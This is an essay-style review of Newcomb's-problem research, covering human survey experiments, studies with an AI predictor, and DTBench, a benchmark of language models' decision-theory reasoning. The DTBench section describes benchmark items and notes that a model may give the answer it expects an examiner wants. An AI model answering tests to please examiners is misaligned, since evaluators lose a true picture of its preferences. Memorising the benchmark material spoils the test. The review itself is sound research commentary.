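The two texts were identical apart from the added sentence, so everyone read about the same flawless record. Study 2 therefore doesn't show that people take both boxes once they hear that the predictor makes mistakes. Two million successes without a failure suggest an error rate below about one in 670,000. Even an error rate that high would reduce the $999,000 advantage of one-boxing under evidential decision theory (EDT) by only about $3, so EDT recommends one-boxing in both studies. The difference was that participants in study 2 had to work out what would happen to the money if the machine were wrong.

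### Why the extra questions might matter

Greene and colleagues doubt that the added sentence caused most of the switch to two boxes. Shafir and Tversky had told their participants something very similar, and most of them still took one box. But no earlier experiment had asked comprehension questions about the outcomes in which the predictor is wrong. Greene and colleagues argue that when people hear that a predictor is almost never wrong, they tend to think only about the outcomes in which it is right. The questions in study 1 may have strengthened that tendency, because they covered only the outcomes in which the predictor is right.

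Participants in study 1 had just worked out two sums, $1 million for refusing the money and $1,000 for taking it, which makes the choice look easy. Participants in study 2 had also worked out that refusing could bring nothing and that taking could bring $1,001,000. With all four sums in mind, it is fairly easy to notice that taking the money adds $1,000 whatever the machine predicted. The answer options may also have helped. In study 1 they included "$1.01 million", a mistake for $1.001 million. In study 2 the researchers replaced this with "$1million plus $1000", which makes the extra thousand easy to see.

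The comparison with Shafir and Tversky supports this view only weakly. The gap between 65% one-boxing in their experiment and 34% in study 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiments took place decades apart and used different stories. Greene and colleagues also excluded people who misunderstood the payoffs, whereas the earlier study had no comprehension questions. Greene and colleagues mention the change of platform but don't discuss what effect it might have had.

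Neal describes in concrete detail how a predictor could work, partly because he thinks this reduces the uncertainty that may itself incline people towards one-boxing. The added sentence about collecting information is much less detailed, but it could have a similar effect. However, if near-perfect prediction requires simulating people's thoughts, as Neal argues, some participants may have found data collection an unconvincing explanation for 2 million correct predictions.

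Greene and colleagues concede that, despite their sentence, a determined reader could still suppose that future events cause the information the machine collects. They doubt that many people read it that way, which seems right.

### Taking a strong correlation for a cause

The paper traces most one-boxing to a tacit rule of thumb that treats two things as causally connected if they are extremely strongly correlated. People who use this rule choose as though refusing $1,000 puts a million in their account, though they needn't believe that it does. The machine's record alone can trigger the rule, so people may still one-box even when the story rules out backward causation.

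The extra questions are supposed to interrupt the habit by making people imagine cases in which a contestant's choice isn't followed by the expected payout. Someone who has just worked out that a contestant can refuse the $1,000 and still get nothing has a vivid example of this.

This heuristic is close to Shafir and Tversky's quasi-magical thinking, in which people also act on a causal link they don't profess to believe in, but it adds an account of what triggers the behaviour and what might stop it. It also fits the size of the change better than Ninan's small doubt does, because a habit that people either use or don't is easier to interrupt. A causalist with such a doubt would switch only if the questions pushed belief in influence (q) below one in a thousand, and a few sums about hypothetical payoffs seem unlikely to do that.

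But the questions could have changed people's choices without changing their assumptions about causes. The quiz in study 2 made participants work through the possibilities one at a time, which Shafir and Tversky found people are often reluctant to do. Someone who had never compared the payoffs case by case might then notice the extra $1,000 and take it. If so, the questions taught people the argument for two-boxing and didn't need to correct a causal habit.

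Participants may also have taken the questions as a hint. If an experimenter asks twice what happens when the machine is wrong, a participant might reasonably conclude that its mistakes will matter.

The studies can't separate these explanations, because the researchers didn't ask participants about their causal beliefs, and an evidentialist would make the same choice as someone who infers causal influence from the machine's record.

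### Who remained in the sample

In each study, Greene and colleagues excluded about 71% of recruits for failing attention checks, ignoring instructions, or getting a comprehension question wrong. The results therefore describe a careful minority. Because the comprehension questions covered both the game show and an unrelated story about a pill, they excluded some people from the Newcomb data for misreading the pill story.

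The harder quiz in study 2 may have excluded one-boxers disproportionately. Suppose a participant tacitly assumes that refusing brings the million. She might well answer "$1 million" when asked what she would get by refusing after the machine predicted that she would take the money. The correct answer is nothing, so the researchers would exclude her. Enough exclusions like this would make the sample lean towards two-boxing even if nobody had changed their mind.

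The stricter quiz can't be the whole explanation, though. The two-boxers who passed the checks made up 4% of all recruits in study 1 (15 of 343) and 19% in study 2 (61 of 320). A stricter quiz can only remove people, so it can't increase the share of recruits who pass and take both boxes. Either the new materials changed people's choices, or the two platforms supplied different kinds of people.

The exclusion rates give some reason to suspect that the difference in platforms affected the results. Doubling the number of questions about the game show should have excluded more people, but the rate stayed the same. Most failures may have come from the attention checks and the pill story. Alternatively, the Prolific recruits may have read more carefully, which could also have made them more likely to notice that the transfer had already happened.

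The manuscript also lists the same question twice in study 2's four-question quiz. The repeated question asks what a contestant gets by taking the $1,000 after the machine predicted a refusal. No question covers the ordinary two-boxing case, in which the contestant takes the $1,000 as the machine predicted. This is probably a typing error, because the manuscript elsewhere describes the quiz as the questions from study 1 plus two about wrong predictions. If participants did see the questions as printed, they worked out the best possible outcome, $1,001,000, twice and never worked out the usual one, $1,000. That would have pushed them towards taking the money, which would be a much less interesting reason for two-boxing.

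### What two-boxers hoped to learn

After choosing, participants were asked to imagine waking up the morning after a hard night out, briefly unable to remember their decision, and to say which decision they would prefer to learn they had made.

Joyce holds that a causal decision theorist who took the $1,000 should hope to learn that she refused it, though she would still defend taking it. He calls an act's value as news its "auspiciousness" and its value as a means to good results its "efficacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the rule that one should perform the efficacious act when the two favor different acts. Joyce also uses this conflict to explain why people feel torn about Newcomb's problem.

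Greene and colleagues expected ordinary two-boxers to have this mixed attitude. Very few did.

| | Preferred to learn they had one-boxed | Preferred to learn they had two-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers, study 1 | 76 | 8 |
| Two-boxers, study 1 | 6 | 9 |
| One-boxers, study 2 | 30 | 1 |
| Two-boxers, study 2 | 5 | 56 |

In study 2, 56 of the 61 two-boxers (92%) preferred to learn that they had two-boxed. They chose as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends, but they didn't distinguish the better choice from the better news, as causal decision theorists do when they defend two-boxing. Greene and colleagues conclude that something else motivates ordinary two-boxers. These participants may simply have noticed that taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, which is the core of the causal argument but much less than the philosophers' full theory.

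Another explanation, less favorable to CDT, is that many two-boxers didn't believe the machine would predict their own choice correctly. If only money matters, learning that you took the $1,000 is better news only when EDT would recommend taking it, which for these prizes requires p to be below 0.5005. The 56 participants therefore gave the same pair of answers as an evidentialist who thinks the machine does no better than a coin toss. They had read that it was more accurate than that, but people don't always apply a stated record to themselves. Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem rule out such doubt, but participants in an online survey need not meet those conditions, and the researchers didn't ask them how likely the machine was to be right.

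The question may also be a poor measure of news preferences. Participants answered it right after choosing, and many people would like to hear that they did what they have just judged sensible. Across both studies, 171 of 191 participants gave the same answer to both questions, and one-boxers were at least as consistent as two-boxers. Having one group make the choice and another answer only the news question would reduce the pressure to be consistent. The paper mentions a 2008 study in which this kind of change mattered. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson found that people valued past and future boring work differently when each person saw only one description, but not when the same person saw both.

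The two-boxers in study 1 are harder to interpret. Six of the 15 preferred to learn that they had one-boxed, a much higher share than in study 2. They might be the few participants who came up with the causal argument on their own and understood what it implied. But a split of 9 to 6 is also roughly what random clicking would produce.

Greene and colleagues used the pill story to test for another possible sign of causal thinking. In it, a patient must take a pill that causes either pleasure or pain, and can't remember whether they have already taken it. Many people are future-biased, meaning they prefer pains to be in the past and pleasures in the future. One explanation is that people give past events less weight because they can't change them. Two-boxers similarly argue that they can't change whether the million is in the box, so the researchers expected more of them to be future-biased.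 In study 2, 23 of 61 two-boxers (38%) and 13 of 31 one-boxers (42%) were future-biased. Study 1 showed no association either. This is weak evidence about anyone's decision theory, since a person can care a lot about past events and still ignore them when choosing.

### From majorities to theories

Greene and colleagues use their results to answer an argument for EDT. According to the argument, one-boxing reveals an evidentialist intuition, and a theory gains some support if it agrees with most people's intuitions, so if most people take one box, we have a reason to accept EDT. Study 2 casts doubt on the claim that most people take one box.

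Even if the proposed explanation for the change in the majority is wrong, a majority that disappears after a few changes to an online survey is weak support for a theory. The majority in study 2 is weak support for CDT for the same reason.

The paper also defends one-boxers against causalists, who might otherwise conclude that most people choose badly. If one-boxers assume that refusing the $1,000 causes them to get the million, CDT recommends refusing it. Greene and colleagues add that people's intuitive judgments fit CDT, since people take one box when they assume a causal connection and two when they don't. But the researchers never measured whether people assume this connection. They inferred it from the same change in choices that it is meant to explain.

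### Separating the three changes

An experimenter could learn much more by randomly assigning people to see the added sentence or not and to answer two questions or four, and by running all four versions on both platforms. If one-boxing fell wherever the sentence appeared, however many questions people answered, the machine's unexplained success would probably account for most of the one-boxing in study 1. If it fell only among people who answered four questions, the salience of the wrong-prediction outcomes would be the better explanation. If one-boxing varied mainly by platform, differences between the people who use each platform would be the better explanation.

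The sentence and the questions might also work only together. Greene and colleagues' account suggests this, because they think the questions show people why the absence of backward causation matters. Testing the changes one at a time would miss such an effect. Keeping about 90 people in each of the eight groups would require about 2,500 recruits if 71% again failed the checks.

Another group should answer the four questions after choosing. The researchers could then exclude the same kinds of people without first drawing anyone's attention to the outcomes of a wrong prediction. If most of this group took one box, the questions must have changed people's choices in study 2. If most took two, the exclusions or the platform would be a better explanation.

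Participants should also answer direct questions about their causal beliefs. If the comprehension questions work by undermining a causal assumption, these answers should change along with the choices, but if the comprehension questions only teach people to compare the payoffs case by case, only the choices should change.

A tacit habit might not show up in what people say, so it would help to vary the machine's track record too. At these prizes, an evidentialist takes one box whether the machine is 80% or 100% accurate. A habit that responds only to very strong correlations should weaken as accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. This test would still miss anyone who treats a weaker correlation as a weaker influence.

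In an older set of experiments, *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, Hagmayer and Sloman (2009) varied the causal story more directly. They proposed that people decide by using a causal model of their situation and treat their own choice as an intervention, much like the "do" in the formula for CDT. They report that in two of their four experiments, participants' choices followed the scenario's causal structure, which supports the idea that ordinary people care about causes when they choose. A Newcomb version could give two groups the same record and payoffs, but tell one that the machine relied on old data and the other that the show waits to see the choice before transferring any money. If the first group took one box as often as the second, participants would be ignoring a causal difference stated in the story.

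The two studies seem to have no direct replications or published replies. Neal's long treatment of Newcomb's problem, from August 2026, cites Shafir and Tversky but not Greene and colleagues. The closest later evidence is in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. Naito and Shirado (2026) also recruited on Prolific, told participants that the contents of the closed box were already fixed, and required them to pass a comprehension check. When an AI was the supposed predictor, between 41% and 45% took one box, so a majority again took both. However, the prizes were only $3 and $1, and participants read nothing about the AI's accuracy.

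Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers in effect consider only two of the four outcomes, those in which prediction and choice match. This fits the idea that two-boxing becomes more common when people consider all four. They also found that one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar ratings of the predictor's accuracy, which fits the causal heuristic less well. If people one-box because they see a strong correlation and treat it as a cause, one-boxers should rate the predictor as more accurate than two-boxers do. However, the average rating was only about 62%, far below the near-perfect correlation that is supposed to trigger the heuristic.

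## Experiments with real money and an AI predictor

The money in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by refusing the $1,000. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), later retitled *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, used real money, but in much smaller amounts. Naito and Shirado ran four online studies with 1,305 participants between February 2025 and March 2026. They preregistered each study, recording their plans before collecting data.

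In the main task, Box A held $1, Box B held either $3 or nothing, and the supposed predictor was an AI system. The other rules were standard, but Naito and Shirado didn't state the AI's accuracy, because they wanted to see what people would assume.

No system actually predicted anyone's choice. In study 1, the program always filled Box B as though it had predicted one-boxing, so one-boxers received $3 and two-boxers received $4. Without a real prediction, taking one box costs a dollar. The paper estimates that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, because about 43% of the people who faced the AI in the first two studies took one box and each gave up that dollar. The dollar is a quarter of a two-boxer's earnings if the AI always predicts one-boxing, and all of them if it always predicts two-boxing.

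### A random device as the baseline

Study 1 had 200 participants. Half saw a robot whose eyes followed their mouse cursor, and 41 of these 100 took one box. The other half saw a picker wheel that randomly determined whether Box B was filled, and 26 of these 100 took one box.

The wheel's result has no connection with the participant's choice, so causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) all recommend taking both boxes. A participant who takes one box gives up a dollar and gets nothing in return. The 26% therefore measures how many people click carelessly, misread the rules or have odd ideas about luck. The rules would be easy to misread, because the wheel picked "one box" or "two boxes" and that result decided what went into Box B, which looks a lot like a forecast. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports no comparison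 with a random device, so it is hard to say how many of its one-boxers would have refused the $1,000 even if a coin toss had decided the transfer.

Study 2 repeated the comparison with 601 people and also varied whether participants interacted with the device before choosing. For the AI, the interaction was eight exchanges with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which asked about the last expensive thing they had bought and their views on luck and regret. The chatbot was instructed to make people feel "predicted" and to finish by claiming to know what they would do next. For the random generator, the interaction was ten practice draws.

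| | Random device | AI predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| **Study 2, no interaction** | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| **Study 2, with interaction** | 15.3% | 42.0% |

*Share of participants who took one box*

The chat made no detectable difference. People who had the chat rated the AI's accuracy at 62.9% on average, and people who had only read the words "AI system" rated it at 62.1%.

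Combining the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds ratio was about 2.0 in study 1 and about 4.3 in study 2, mainly because fewer people took one box with the random device in study 2, while one-boxing with the AI hardly changed. Participants in study 1 had to move their cursor over the wheel until a progress bar filled, which may have made some of them feel that they influenced the result.

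The paper also claims that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a "predictive authority". That figure is too high if some of them would have taken one box anyway. Subtracting the baseline rate of one-boxing leaves 15 percentage points in study 1 and 27 to 30 points in study 2. But subtraction may remove too much. If the 15.3% who took one box in study 2's baseline were clicking at random, about as many random clickers would have taken two boxes. Roughly 31% of participants would then have been clicking at random, and around 40% of the others took one box when they faced the AI.

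The baseline corrects only for mistakes that people make equally often with both devices. The effect still includes people who think an AI might respond to their choice but a wheel wouldn't.

### The threshold for $1 and $3

With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is even slightly better than chance. Here Box B is worth only three times as much as Box A, so EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above (1 + A/B)/2, or two thirds.

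After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants in study 2 imagined playing the task 100 times and estimated how often the AI would predict the choice they had made. The average was about 62%. If the AI is right that often about both choices, then

- one-boxing is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86,
- two-boxing is worth 0.38 × $3 + $1 = $2.14.

An evidentialist with the average belief should take both boxes. At the usual prizes, the same 62% would favour one-boxing by $239,000.

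The small prizes also rule out Ninan's explanation in its original form. A causalist should take one box only if their belief in influence (q) exceeds the ratio of the sure prize to the uncertain one (A/B). That ratio is one in a thousand at the usual prizes but one in three here, so a vague doubt about the set-up isn't enough. Even if a causalist treats the predictor's 62% accuracy as influence, q is only 24%, which is still below the threshold. Naito and Shirado chose these sums so that they could afford to pay people and the sure dollar would still be worth having.

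The calculation uses the average rating, and an average of 62% is compatible with many participants being well above the threshold. If a third of participants rated the AI at 90% and the rest at 48%, the average would be 62%, and the first group should take one box according to EDT. But in that case one-boxers should have given higher ratings than two-boxers, and Naito and Shirado found no significant difference. The p-value was 0.634 among people who had chatted with the AI and 0.080 among those who hadn't, which leaves room for a modest difference in the second group.

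A bigger problem is that one-boxers estimated only how often the AI would foresee one-boxing, and two-boxers only how often it would foresee two-boxing. EDT requires both estimates from the same person. A one-boxer who answered 62% might think that the AI predicts one-boxing 62% of the time whatever people do, in which case she loses a dollar by taking one box. Or she might think that it correctly predicts two-boxing more than 71% of the time, in which case one-boxing has the higher conditional expected payoff. Neal's conditions avoid this difficulty, but these participants had no accuracy figure to work from.

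The calculations above also assume that each dollar is equally valuable. For a risk-averse person who values money by its square root, the threshold rises from 67% to 73%. Being risk-seeking barely lowers it, because the forecast changes the payoff by $3 whichever option a person chooses. It is therefore puzzling that, in one of the paper's exploratory analyses, people who described themselves as more willing to take risks were more likely to take one box (p = 0.003), since two-boxing is the same gamble with a dollar added. Perhaps they liked the idea of giving up a guaranteed dollar.

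### Job interviews, data coupons and freelance work

In study 3, 303 people read three everyday versions of the problem, with no money at stake. Each person saw one version with an AI predictor, one with human experts and one with no prediction.

In the first scenario, you have finished interviewing with one company. It has already decided whether to make you an offer, and it made one only if it predicted that you wouldn't interview elsewhere. Another company now invites you to interview, and declining counts as one-boxing. In the second, a phone company has already given a discounted plan to customers it expected to use little data, and you can now claim or decline a free 5GB coupon. In the third, a freelancing platform has already given priority for a well-paid task to people it expected to apply for that task alone, and you can apply for just that task or for a lower-paid one as well.

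Participants chose the one-boxing option in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when human experts did. So the effect isn't specific to AI, as Naito and Shirado acknowledge. They suggest that people adjust their behavior to what they expect institutions, audiences and other people to predict, and that AI systems are a new example of such predictors.

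The scenarios state that the decision is final and that no future action can affect it, but in real situations like these, such actions often do have consequences. Employers sometimes hear about a candidate's other interviews and can withdraw offers. A participant who declined the second interview may have been guarding against that, or may have felt some loyalty to the first company. This would also help explain why human experts had more effect than an AI, since people can easily imagine a manager changing his mind.

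The coupon scenario differs in structure from Newcomb's problem because the company predicts whether you are a low-data or a high-data user, not whether you will claim the coupon. Claiming it is at most a sign of which type you are, as smoking is a sign of the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, and most people already know roughly how much data they use. An evidentialist who knows their own usage has little reason to turn down 5GB.

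The comparison group is also less informative than the random wheel. In two of the scenarios, the version without a prediction leaves out the rule connecting the choice with the reward, so participants have much less to misread. Only the freelancing version replaces the prediction with a random draw. In the interview version, participants even read that the company's decision was "based on this prediction", although no prediction has been mentioned. None of the scenarios gives the prediction's accuracy or enough about the payoffs to work out what EDT would recommend.

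### Five rounds with feedback

In study 4, 201 people played the $1 and $3 game five times. After each round they saw what the AI had predicted and what they had won. Unknown to them, the AI predicted one-boxing every time for 100 participants and two-boxing every time for the other 101.

One-boxing stayed roughly steady in the first group but fell from about 52% to about 31% in the second. The AI's apparent accuracy in the second group therefore rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, although the program had not learned anything. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling dynamic, in which believing in the prediction changes people's behaviour until the prediction looks accurate.

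A simpler explanation is that one-boxers in the second group kept opening an empty box, while two-boxers kept getting a dollar. People who noticed this would switch to taking both boxes whether or not they thought the AI was accurate. One-boxers in the first group won $3 every time, so they had no such reason to change. The decline also doesn't help separate evidentialists from people who believe their choice determines what is in the box, because an empty box after one-boxing should weaken both that belief and the belief that the AI is accurate.

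The paper puts more emphasis on the 31% who still took one box in the last round, twice the share who did so with a random device in study 2. It describes them as persisting after five failed predictions in a row. But participants made each choice before seeing that round's result, so they had seen at most four failures before their last choice. And those who took one box in round five had not necessarily taken it and lost in every earlier round.

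Playing several rounds also gives people an ordinary causal reason to take one box. Participants didn't know that the AI's predictions were fixed, so they could reasonably try to teach it to expect one-boxing in later rounds. Neal excludes this motive from a genuine Newcomb problem, and notes that this probably means nobody can play more than once. The motive disappears in the fifth and last round, so that round is the best one to look at.

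### Internal coherence

Naito and Shirado call their explanation "predictive binding". A participant first anticipates what she will do and assumes that the AI has probably foreseen it. She also assumes that she will choose as she anticipated, which Naito and Shirado call internal coherence. If both assumptions are strong, only two outcomes seem possible, one box containing $3 or two boxes containing $1 in total, and one-boxing looks like the obvious choice. Naito and Shirado don't consider this irrational. They think participants mix causal and evidential reasoning, and that an AI predictor may shift the mixture towards the evidential kind.

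To test the idea, they fitted a model to the choices in study 2. Let c be the strength of internal coherence. (The paper writes q, which here already stands for belief in influence.) If c is 0, the choice tells the participant nothing about the prediction, and the advantage of one-boxing is −A. If c is 1, the advantage is (2p − 1)B − A, the evidentialist's formula, with each participant's own accuracy rating as p. The probability of one-boxing is then

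c × σ(τ[(2p − 1)B − A]) + (1 − c) × σ(−τA).

The function σ turns an advantage into a probability, and τ measures how strongly people respond to the size of the advantage. Each participant chose only once, so the model has one value of c for everyone who faced the AI and another for everyone who faced the random generator. A c of 0.7 could mean that 70% of people reasoned evidentially, or that each person was 70% likely to do so.

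The mixture fitted better than a purely causal model or random choice, but only slightly better than a purely evidential model. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts people left out of the fitting, where lower is better, the mixture scored 713, against 716 for the evidential model, 729 for the causal model and 830 for random choice. The causal model was unlikely to fit well because A is the same in every condition, so the model must predict as much one-boxing with a random generator as with an AI.

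None of the four models fits well. Judging from the published percentages, a model with no theory of reasoning, only a separate one-boxing rate for the AI group and the random group, would score about 670. The mixture model therefore leaves unexplained much of the difference between the two groups, which is the study's main finding.

The estimates of c are also imprecise. The estimate was 0.68 for the AI group, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.93, and 0.44 for the random group, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.84. The model's prior for c had an average of 0.5 and a range of about 0.09 to 0.91, so the random group's choices hardly changed the estimate. They couldn't have changed it much, because the two kinds of reasoning agree when someone thinks the device matches her choice half the time. Causal and evidential reasoning then both value one-boxing at a dollar less than two-boxing, so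 her choice doesn't show which she used. The estimated probability that c was higher with the AI is 82.6%, which Naito and Shirado acknowledge falls short of the usual standard.

It isn't clear why c should be higher with an AI predictor. Internal coherence concerns whether people do what they expect to do, which shouldn't depend on who or what fills the box. The proposed explanation is that a trusted predictor makes the future feel partly settled. That may be right, but the model doesn't measure this feeling.

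### Belief in influence as a rival explanation

Some participants may have thought that their choice affected what was in Box B. This is an understandable suspicion in an online game, where Box B is an entry in a computer program. Participants see its contents only after choosing, so the program could easily fill it at the last moment.

The mixture model can't rule this out. A causalist who takes the AI's accuracy to mean that their choice influences what is in Box B has the same advantage formula as an evidentialist, so the model would fit equally well if every participant were a causalist. Some would accept that Box B was settled, and others would think they could influence it. An earlier version of the supplement called the two components "independent action" and "internal coherence". The later version calls them causal and evidential reasoning, but the equations and estimates are the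 same. The new names are an interpretation, and the model gives no separate evidence for them.

The accuracy ratings are more useful. Someone who takes one box because she believes in influence needs a q above one third. If she also thinks the AI is otherwise guessing, she should expect it to match her choice more than two thirds of the time. One-boxers' ratings were not clearly higher than two-boxers', which suggests that few one-boxers had a belief this strong.

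This evidence isn't decisive, again because the question covered only one choice. Suppose a participant gives q = 0.4 and thinks that, if her choice has no influence, Box B has a 37% chance of being full. She expects the AI to match her one-boxing 62% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.37), which is the average answer. Yet one-boxing is worth 20 cents more to her on purely causal grounds. Her belief that her choice might have an influence would have shown only if the survey had also asked how often the AI would foresee two-boxing, because she would have answered 78%.

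The ratings fit the evidential account just as poorly. If most one-boxers thought the AI was about 62% accurate for both choices, they acted against EDT as well as CDT. Many of them probably never combined their estimate with the prizes. They may have compared only $3 with $1, the prizes when the AI is right. Naito and Shirado's idea that people consider only outcomes in which the prediction matches the choice explains this better than their claim that people reason evidentially, since a careful evidentialist would also count the 38% of cases in which the AI is wrong. But a person can leave those cases out because she takes her choice as a sign of what is in the box, thinks it controls what is in the box, or hasn't thought about the connection at all.

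## DTBench, a test of what models understand and what they prefer

Naito and Shirado couldn't tell whether their one-boxers had thought about causes. With language models, researchers can investigate this by asking separately what each decision theory recommends and what the model itself would do. DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) consists of multiple-choice questions of both kinds. The best models now answer nearly all the questions about the theories correctly, and models that do well on them tend to choose as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. The best models are therefore unlikely to be taking one box because they don't understand the causal argument for taking both, but these results don't show what reasoning they do use.

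### The two kinds of question

Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions in DTBench and introduced the dataset with colleagues in 2024. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form. The 407 capability questions are about situations in which someone has accurately predicted a model's behaviour, or in which the model is dealing with a near copy of itself. The 130 attitude questions are about which choice or theory the model favours.

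A capability question concerns what follows from a theory, so it has a correct answer. Even a convinced causalist can correctly say what EDT recommends. Attitude questions have no correct answers, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, leaves them out of the accuracy scores it publishes for DTBench. Emery Cooper, a second specialist in the field, checked the answers independently. Random guessing would score 40%, which suggests that most questions have only two or three options.

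### A question of each kind

This capability question is an invented example. On Monday, a developer studies a model's past answers and predicts whether it will accept a $20 bonus on Tuesday. If she expects it to decline, she puts $500 in an account for it that day. Her predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever way the model chooses. On Tuesday she offers the bonus. Would causal decision theory (CDT) recommend accepting or declining?

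CDT recommends accepting, because accepting is worth 500m + 20 dollars and declining is worth 500m, where m is the probability that the $500 is in the account. EDT recommends declining, because a model that declines can expect 0.9 × $500 = $450, and one that accepts can expect 0.1 × $500 + $20 = $70.

Now suppose the developer waits until she has seen the choice, then pays the $500 with 90% probability if the model declined and 10% if it accepted. EDT's calculation stays the same, but CDT now recommends declining too, because declining raises the chance of getting the $500. A model that treats every strong correlation as a cause would answer "decline" both times and get the first version wrong. If a model had merely learned that CDT always takes the sure sum, it would get the second version wrong, because it would answer "accept" in both.

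Details of this kind matter a lot when the chooser is an AI system. If the developer had made her prediction by running a copy of the model on the same question, the model might not know whether it was the copy. CDT could then recommend declining even in the first version, by Neal's argument about simulations. A question has to rule such possibilities in or out to have one correct answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, contains a real example of an attitude question. It includes part of the model's reasoning about a problem known as XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor sends an agent a letter demanding $100 million. It sends the letter only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal, which will cost $150 million, and the agent will refuse. The question is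 whether the agent should pay after receiving the letter.

EDT recommends paying. After receiving the letter, an agent who pays can be sure there is no scandal and loses $100 million, while one who refuses loses $150 million. CDT recommends refusing, because paying does not prevent a scandal.

Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends refusing, but it does so by comparing policies. If s is the probability of a scandal, an agent with a policy of paying expects to lose 100(1 − s) + 150s million dollars, and an agent with a policy of refusing expects to lose 150s million. If scandals happen 1% of the time, the agent who pays expects to lose $100.5 million, while the agent who refuses rarely gets a letter and expects to lose $1.5 million.

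Mythos 5 chose to refuse. It dismissed EDT's recommendation as "managing the news". It also recognised the problem from a 2017 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for refusing, and identified "the expected answer". Attitude questions are supposed to reveal preferences, but a model familiar with the literature may instead give the answer it thinks the examiner wants.

### What a score of 98% shows

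Cooper and colleagues report that Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly in August 2026, or about 399 out of 407. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it would have to know about 97% of the answers to score this high. The test's makers think a perfect reasoner would score 100% or very close to it, so models have little room left to improve on these questions.

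To work out what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, a model has to hold the money in the boxes fixed while comparing the two choices, even though the problem says the money is strongly correlated with the choice. A model that couldn't tell a sign from a cause would get many such questions wrong. The score is therefore good evidence that Fable 5 can understand that the choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes and draw the right conclusion.

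A model could get some of the answers right by following a rule of thumb, since CDT recommends defecting, accepting or taking both boxes in most of the famous problems. Most DTBench questions are original, so a model can't just recall published answers, but it could still apply the rule to a new story. Questions that reverse the causal facts, like the second version of the developer's offer, protect best against this.

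The more important limitation is that a capability question specifies which kind of reasoning to use. "What would CDT recommend?" directs the model to think about causes. When asked only which option to take, the model doesn't have to use what it knows. It could correctly give CDT's answer on request, then choose as though its choice determined what was in the box. Its belief in influence (q in the earlier notation) would be zero in the first answer and effectively 2p − 1 in the second. Shafir and Tversky's quasi-magical thinkers show the same mismatch between what they say they believe and what they do.

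To detect this mismatch, it would help to ask a model that has just taken one box what it would have received if it had taken both. Neither kind of DTBench question tests the model's causal belief about its own choice as directly.

Applying a named theory also seems easier than judging whether it is any good. DTBench makes up a fifth of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues built to measure reasoning on questions that experiments can't settle. The rest of the index measures how well models rate arguments in fields such as philosophy and how logically consistent their answers are. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score in August, at 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that the ceiling is about 91. A model may therefore know exactly what CDT recommends and still be mediocre at judging the arguments for following it.

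### Abler models give more evidential answers

In the 2024 paper, models with higher capability scores more often chose EDT's recommendation when it differed from CDT's. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post about informal polls of models, recalls that one-boxing was also associated with higher scores on two general measures of ability.

DTBench's makers have since calculated the correlations separately by developer. A correlation (r) of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

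| Correlation of EDT-aligned answers with | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| DTBench capability score | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| TextArena score, a general measure of ability | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 (flagship models) | 0.45 |

Across all developers, the correlation between attitudes and the capability score is about 0.8, and it falls only to 0.78 without Anthropic's models. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in attitudes that a straight line accounts for, is 94% for Anthropic's models and 30% for OpenAI's.

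A correlation of 0.97 is very high, but models from one company are not independent cases. Each resembles the one before it in training data and methods, and almost everything about them has changed steadily over time. Release date predicts the attitudes of Anthropic's flagship models just as well as their understanding of decision theory does, so something else that changed between releases could explain those attitudes.

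Anthropic avoided part of this difficulty by running its models at different levels of effort, a setting that controls how much computation a model spends on an answer. Both the capability score and agreement with EDT rose with effort. A model's training data and release date are the same at every level, so they can't explain a change within that model. The DTBench paper made the same comparison for recent models but found it too noisy to be informative, because extra effort hardly improved capability scores that were already high.

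The models that are best at working out CDT's recommendation one-box the most. If language models one-boxed because of the tacit causal assumption that Greene and colleagues attribute to people, these models should one-box the least. That assumption is therefore a poor explanation for one-boxing by the most capable models, though it may still explain some one-boxing by weaker ones.

### Possible explanations for the link

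Perhaps all models lean towards EDT equally strongly, and more capable ones are just better at finding the option that fits the leaning. Suppose, for illustration, that a model picks the EDT option 90% of the time when it understands a scenario and picks between two options at random when it doesn't. A model that understands 20% of scenarios will then give the EDT answer 58% of the time, and one that understands 97% of them will give it 89% of the time, even though both have the same leaning.

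DTBench's makers tested this explanation with groups of capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form it is

P(EDT-aligned answer) = σ(a + b × local capability + c × global capability),

where σ turns any number into a probability. Local capability is the model's score on the capability questions about that scenario, and global capability is its overall ability. If abler models only apply a shared leaning more skilfully, then c should be zero, because overall ability shouldn't matter once we know how well a model understands the scenario in front of it. The makers found that global capability still predicted the answers.

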